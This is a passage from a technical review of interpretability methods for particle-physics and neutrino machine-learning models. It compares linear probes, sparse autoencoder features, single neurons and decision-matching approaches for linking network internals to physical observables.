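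A second kind of corruption, which exchanged whole jets, gave the same signs but probably has the same weakness. A clearer test would use a top jet as the clean input and a background jet as the corrupted one. After the first class attention layer, the average logit difference is about +3.7 for top jets and −2.5 for background, so the denominator would be about 6.

### What linear probes found

Rai and Ganguly used linear probes to find out what the network represents. A linear probe predicts a designed variable from a weighted sum of the numbers in a layer, so fitting one means finding the direction that best matches the variable. They averaged each of the 128 numbers over the particles in a jet, fitted the weights on one set of jets, and calculated R² on other jets. R² is the fraction of the variable's variance that the probe explains.

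Most of their variables are built from energy correlators, which are sums over pairs or triplets of particles:

e₂ = Σ zᵢ zⱼ θᵢⱼ

e₃ = Σ zᵢ zⱼ zₖ θᵢⱼ θᵢₖ θⱼₖ

Here z is a particle's share of the jet's transverse momentum and θ is the angle between two particles. A jet with two prongs contains energetic pairs that are far apart but few such triplets, so e₃ is small compared with powers of e₂. The ratios C₂ = e₃/e₂² and D₂ = e₃/e₂³ can therefore identify two-prong jets. C₃ and N₃ identify three-prong jets using groups of four particles. τ₂₁ and τ₃₂ identify two-prong and three-prong jets, respectively, by measuring how closely the particles follow a given number of axes.

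| Variable | Designed to identify | R² before any attention | Highest R² in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet mass | – | 0.862 | 0.972 |
| C₂ | Two prongs | 0.670 | 0.945 |
| D₂ | Two prongs | 0.639 | 0.845 |
| τ₂₁ | Two prongs | 0.189 | 0.672 |
| N₃ | Three prongs | 0.374 | 0.804 |
| C₃ | Three prongs | 0.303 | 0.672 |
| τ₃₂ | Three prongs | 0.310 | 0.581 |

A top jet should have three prongs, but the probes recovered the two-prong observables C₂ and D₂ better than the three-prong observables C₃ and N₃. Rai and Ganguly infer that the network solves the easier problem of finding the two prongs from the W boson.

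Jet mass could explain some of these scores, since the network represents it almost perfectly and the other variables depend on it. Rai and Ganguly checked this for D₂ and τ₃₂ by subtracting the part of each that a cubic function of mass could predict. In this check, which used more jets than the table, the highest R² fell from 0.903 to 0.807 for D₂ and from 0.660 to 0.531 for τ₃₂. Mass therefore doesn't explain why the probes recover D₂ better than τ₃₂. They didn't repeat the check for C₂, C₃ or N₃, so the comparison between two-prong and three-prong energy correlators doesn't control for mass.

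Unlike mutual information, R² also depends on whether a variable is expressed on, say, a linear or a logarithmic scale. Suppose the values along a direction follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A linear probe can reach an R² of 1 for a designed variable equal to those values. If the variable is their exponential, the best linear probe reaches only 0.58, although the direction still determines the variable completely. C₃ may score lower than C₂ partly because its distribution has a different shape. Rai and Ganguly acknowledge that linear probes can miss information, so each R² is a lower bound. However, differences between lower bounds don't show which variable the network represents best.

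### Decodable is not the same as used

The probes show that someone could calculate D₂ fairly accurately from the network's internal numbers, but not that the network uses it. Averaging and weighting the particles' numbers might also recover some of these variables from an untrained transformer, but Rai and Ganguly report no results for one.

Rai and Ganguly's other evidence on the use of two-prong structure is mixed. Three of the six heads give more weight to pairs with a large combined mass (correlations of 0.44 to 0.50), and the decay of a W boson produces such pairs. But in four of the six, attention to triplets differs more between top and background jets than attention to pairs does. They suggest that the heads use three-prong patterns to decide which particles to attend to, and then record mostly two-prong information. This is possible, but they did not test whether removing the two-prong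 information makes classification worse.

Even information that the network clearly uses may be in a form that a later component can't use directly. A linear classifier trained on the output of the fourth attention layer has an AUC of 0.977. When Rai and Ganguly applied the network's own final classifier to the same output, the AUC was 0.111. Reversing that ranking would give 0.889, so the final classifier was still picking up a lot of information. The class attention layers normally rearrange the information before the final classifier receives it. To find out whether the network uses D₂, an analyst would have to change the activations along its direction and run the later layers on the result.

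### A sparse autoencoder for neutrino events

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) carried out interventions of this kind in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*. They studied PolarBERT, a transformer trained on simulated data from IceCube, a detector made of light sensors buried in the Antarctic ice. PolarBERT summarises each event in 256 numbers, from which a small output network estimates the neutrino's direction.

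To find directions worth naming, they trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. An encoder turns the activations h into feature activations zⱼ, and a decoder uses these to rebuild h:

ĥ = b + Σ zⱼ fⱼ

The vector fⱼ is the direction of feature j, and b is a constant. A common loss, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, is

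loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ zⱼ |fⱼ|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second discourages using many features. Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, and all the feature directions have length 1. Two features, one along each neuron, would reconstruct the activations exactly with a penalty of 7λ. A single feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) with an activation of 5 would also reconstruct them exactly, with a penalty of only 5λ. If this combination occurs often in the data, training will tend to produce a feature for it.

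Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on how many features can be active. Their autoencoder has 1,024 features and keeps only the largest activations in each batch of events, so that 16 features are active per event on average. A small extra term makes features that have been inactive for a while reconstruct whatever the others missed. Without it, 286 features in the full-scale run never became active. Replacing the summaries with the autoencoder's reconstructions moved the estimated direction by only 0.65° on average, whereas replacing every summary with the average summary moved it by 56°.

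### Matching features to physical quantities

The autoencoder received no physical labels. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues assigned them afterwards in three steps, using separate sets of events for training, discovery, validation and interventions:

1. Rank the features by how well their activations separate events with a property from events without it.
2. Repeat the test on new events, and on events matched in total light, number of pulses and neutrino direction.
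3. Remove or change the feature and measure how an output responds.

The second step has the same purpose as conditional mutual information, and some candidates failed it. One picked out "clean" events, in which few pulses are likely to be noise, with an AUC of 0.63, but in matched events its AUC was 0.55, close to chance.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found that most of the 1,024 features fit none of the properties they tested. The best fit was a feature with an AUC of 0.91 for clean events and at least 0.79 in every matched comparison. Clean events are also brighter, and this feature distinguished bright clean events from dim clean ones with an AUC of 0.82, so they call it a "bright-clean" feature. Another feature, with an AUC of 0.84, responds to events dominated by "auxiliary" pulses, which the detector did not fully record and which are more often noise.

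### The same features, used by one output and not another

Removing the bright-clean feature hardly affected the estimated direction. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second output network on the same summaries to predict how large the error in the direction would be. This network did depend on the feature:

| Removed from the summary | Change in direction error | Change in predicted log error |
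|---|---|---|
| Bright-clean feature | +0.03° | +0.31 |
| 194 features that weaken as auxiliary pulses increase | −0.02° | +0.78 |
| Auxiliary feature | 0.00° | −0.06 |
| 135 features that strengthen as auxiliary pulses increase | −0.01° | −0.09 |

The last column gives changes in log(1 + predicted error in degrees), so a change of +0.31 multiplies (1 + predicted error) by 1.36. The signs make sense, because removing evidence that an event is bright and clean should raise the predicted error.

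The direction column slightly understates how much the features matter, because an estimate can move without its average error changing much. If an estimate is 10° off and moves by 1° in a random direction, its error grows by only about 0.025° on average. The removals may therefore have moved individual estimates by a degree or so, which is still very little compared with the 56° from replacing the whole summary.

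Removing one feature did raise the direction error, by 15.0° for bright clean events and 10.9° for dim ones. Its average activation rises with total light, but it barely separates high from low light in individual events (AUC 0.53), so it failed the tests for a label. Amplifying it also increased the error. As in the earlier example of a neuron whose activation always lies between 9 and 11, the increase in error from setting the feature to zero doesn't show that its variation carries information.

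A network can therefore use a decodable variable for one output but not for another. Even a successful intervention on D₂ in the top-quark tagger would show only how that network's classification uses D₂, and a new output trained on the same layers might use it differently.

### Were sparse features necessary?

The new output network is good at selecting well-measured events. The median direction error over all events is 51.3°. Keeping the 20% with the most light lowers it to 20.2°, and keeping the 20% with the lowest predicted error lowers it to 3.2°. The output network uses all 256 numbers in the summary, not the sparse features, and a linear model trained on the same numbers also reaches 3.2°. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues needed the autoencoder only to investigate what the output network relied on.

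They compared its features with two simpler alternatives, principal components and linear probes. The tenth principal component of the summary had an AUC of 0.85 for clean events, compared with 0.91 for the bright-clean feature. For auxiliary-dominated events, the component and the auxiliary feature performed about equally well. Linear probes usually matched or beat the best single feature, as expected, since a probe is trained with the labels and can use every number in the summary. One probe separated events with large and small direction errors with an AUC of 0.925, although no single feature passed the tests for that property.

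The study did not test the 256 individual numbers in the summary, so it gives no evidence on whether sparse features match physical quantities better than single neurons do. That comparison would take little work, because the same three steps apply to any number the network computes. It would need to allow for the autoencoder having four times as many candidates.

### Matching decisions instead of neurons

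Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2021), in *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, look for a few designed variables that together make the same decisions as the classifier, so they don't have to choose a unit to read. They compare a variable with the classifier using the average decision ordering, which is the fraction of pairs of one signal jet and one background jet that the two rank in the same order. It resembles Kendall's tau, except that Kendall's tau also includes pairs from the same class.

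Mutual information would not serve this purpose, because a scrambled but reversible copy of a classifier's output would score perfectly and still make different decisions. Faucett and colleagues instead build up a set of variables in four steps:

1. Find the variable that agrees with the classifier on the most pairs.
2. Collect the pairs on which they disagree.
3. Find the variable that agrees best with the classifier on those pairs.
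4. Train a small network on all the variables found so far, and return to step 2 with this network in place of the single variable.

Faucett and colleagues applied this to a convolutional network that separates W-boson jets from ordinary ones. Its AUC was 0.9531, while a small network given six standard variables reached 0.9504. To explain the gap, they searched 7,545 other formulas for variables to add to the six. These formulas generalise e₂ and e₃ to other groups of particles and other powers of momentum and angle. The best one sums over groups of four particles and squares each momentum share, so it gives more weight to energetic particles. Adding it raised the small network's AUC to 0.9528, which matches the convolutional network's within the uncertainty.

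The physicists also learned from the new variable what kind of information they had left out. Squaring the momentum shares makes the variable sensitive to whether one particle has split into two travelling in the same direction. Physicists often avoid such variables because they are harder to calculate from theory. The best candidate without this sensitivity raised the AUC only to 0.9507.

Although performance now matched the convolutional network's, agreement with the network's decisions was 97.1% with seven variables, the same as with six. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two classifiers with these AUCs and unrelated errors would agree on about 91% of pairs. Faucett and colleagues acknowledge that some of the network's information is still missing.

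Their search can also underrate a variable whose relation to the class rises and then falls. W-boson jets cluster around a mass of 80 GeV, so both low and high masses suggest background. The published AUC for mass is 0.898, and its agreement with the network is 80.7%. These figures can't describe the same ranking, because a ranking that is right on 89.8% of pairs must agree with the network, which is right on 95.3%, on at least 85.1%. The AUC probably came from a small network that had learned where the peak is, while the agreement was calculated from the mass itself. Because the search adds one variable at a time, it can also miss two that are useful only together, such as the inputs to an "exactly one" neuron.

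Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, also relate a classifier's behaviour to designed variables without reading its neurons. For each jet, they make 50,000 slightly altered copies and fit a small network to the resulting changes in the classifier's output. They then take this network's second derivative with respect to two different particles, which is nonzero when the effect of one particle depends on the other. For example, it is 0 for a + b and 1 for ab. They check whether the pairs that interact most also contribute most to the designed variable e₂.

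For jets with two prongs, the rank correlation was about 0.3 in a Particle Transformer and about 0 in a transformer that receives no information about pairs. The alignment with energy correlators that Rai and Ganguly found may therefore come partly from the pair properties built into the design. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the fits explained about 99% of the variation in the Particle Transformer's output but only about 85% in the other network's.

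### What physicists want from an explanation

Decision matching ignores the neurons, and whether that matters depends on the question. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish two things physicists ask of a model. Interpretability is the ability to understand or approximate how the model turns inputs into outputs. Explainability is the ability to connect that understanding to existing physical knowledge, so it requires at least some interpretability.

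How much of each is needed depends on the use. Gambhir and colleagues think a claimed discovery needs both. A network that only speeds up an existing simulation can remain largely opaque, provided physicists have checked where it is reliable and where it fails.

Finding a circuit of attention heads is a step towards interpretability, and claiming that the circuit detects W bosons is an attempt at an explanation. The neutrino study by Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues made progress on interpretability without reaching an explanation. They found one direction in the summary that accounts for 98% of the direction output's total sensitivity to small changes, but it matches no physical quantity they tested. That total comes from a minority of events, and for the typical event this direction accounts for almost none of the sensitivity. Decision matching approximates the whole classifier using known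 quantities. That may be enough for a physicist who wants to know which information a classifier uses, but it can't show which neuron to remove or why a network fails on a particular kind of jet.

### Neurons or learned features?

The main objection to using sparse features as the unit of analysis is that they depend on choices made in training the autoencoder. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, and their own results partly support this. They trained four autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. A bright-clean feature appeared in all four and passed every test in three. The auxiliary feature passed every test in only one autoencoder and had no counterpart in another.

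The results also depend on what the autoencoder is trained to preserve, which layer it is trained on and how many features it has. Two autoencoders trained only to preserve the direction output had no bright-clean feature, and their best candidate had an AUC of 0.53. In the second layer of PolarBERT, one feature followed the depth of an event in the ice with an AUC of 0.986, but no feature in the final layer passed the tests for depth. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, of which 2%, 35% and 65%, respectively, were inactive throughout a sample of 10 million words and word fragments. A list of features is therefore partly a description of the autoencoder, and Korznikov and colleagues' high scores with nearly random directions are stronger evidence of this.

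Neurons avoid these problems because the trained network defines them. Two analysts who examine neuron L2N12 in Roxlo and Reece's network are studying the same quantity, which they can calculate exactly from the weights. Removing it affects nothing else in its layer. An autoencoder also fails to capture part of the activations. Templeton and colleagues' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could lie outside every feature. The network may therefore represent a concept even if an analyst finds no feature for it.

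The argument for reading single neurons is much stronger in some layers than in others. In Roxlo and Reece's network, the activation functions give single neurons a special role. The 256 numbers in PolarBERT's summary are running totals to which many layers have added, as are the numbers in the top-quark tagger's list for each particle. No activation function acts on these totals one by one, so there is less reason to expect training to align a physical quantity with one number than with a mixture of several. Probes and sparse features are more natural tools for the totals, but the neurons inside each layer do have activation functions and remain candidates for reading one at a time.

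A fair comparison would use one of those inner layers. An analyst could score equal numbers of its neurons, features from several autoencoders, and random directions against the same designed variables, using events that were not used in the search. Removing the best match of each kind would then show whether the classifier needs the unit that is easiest to label.
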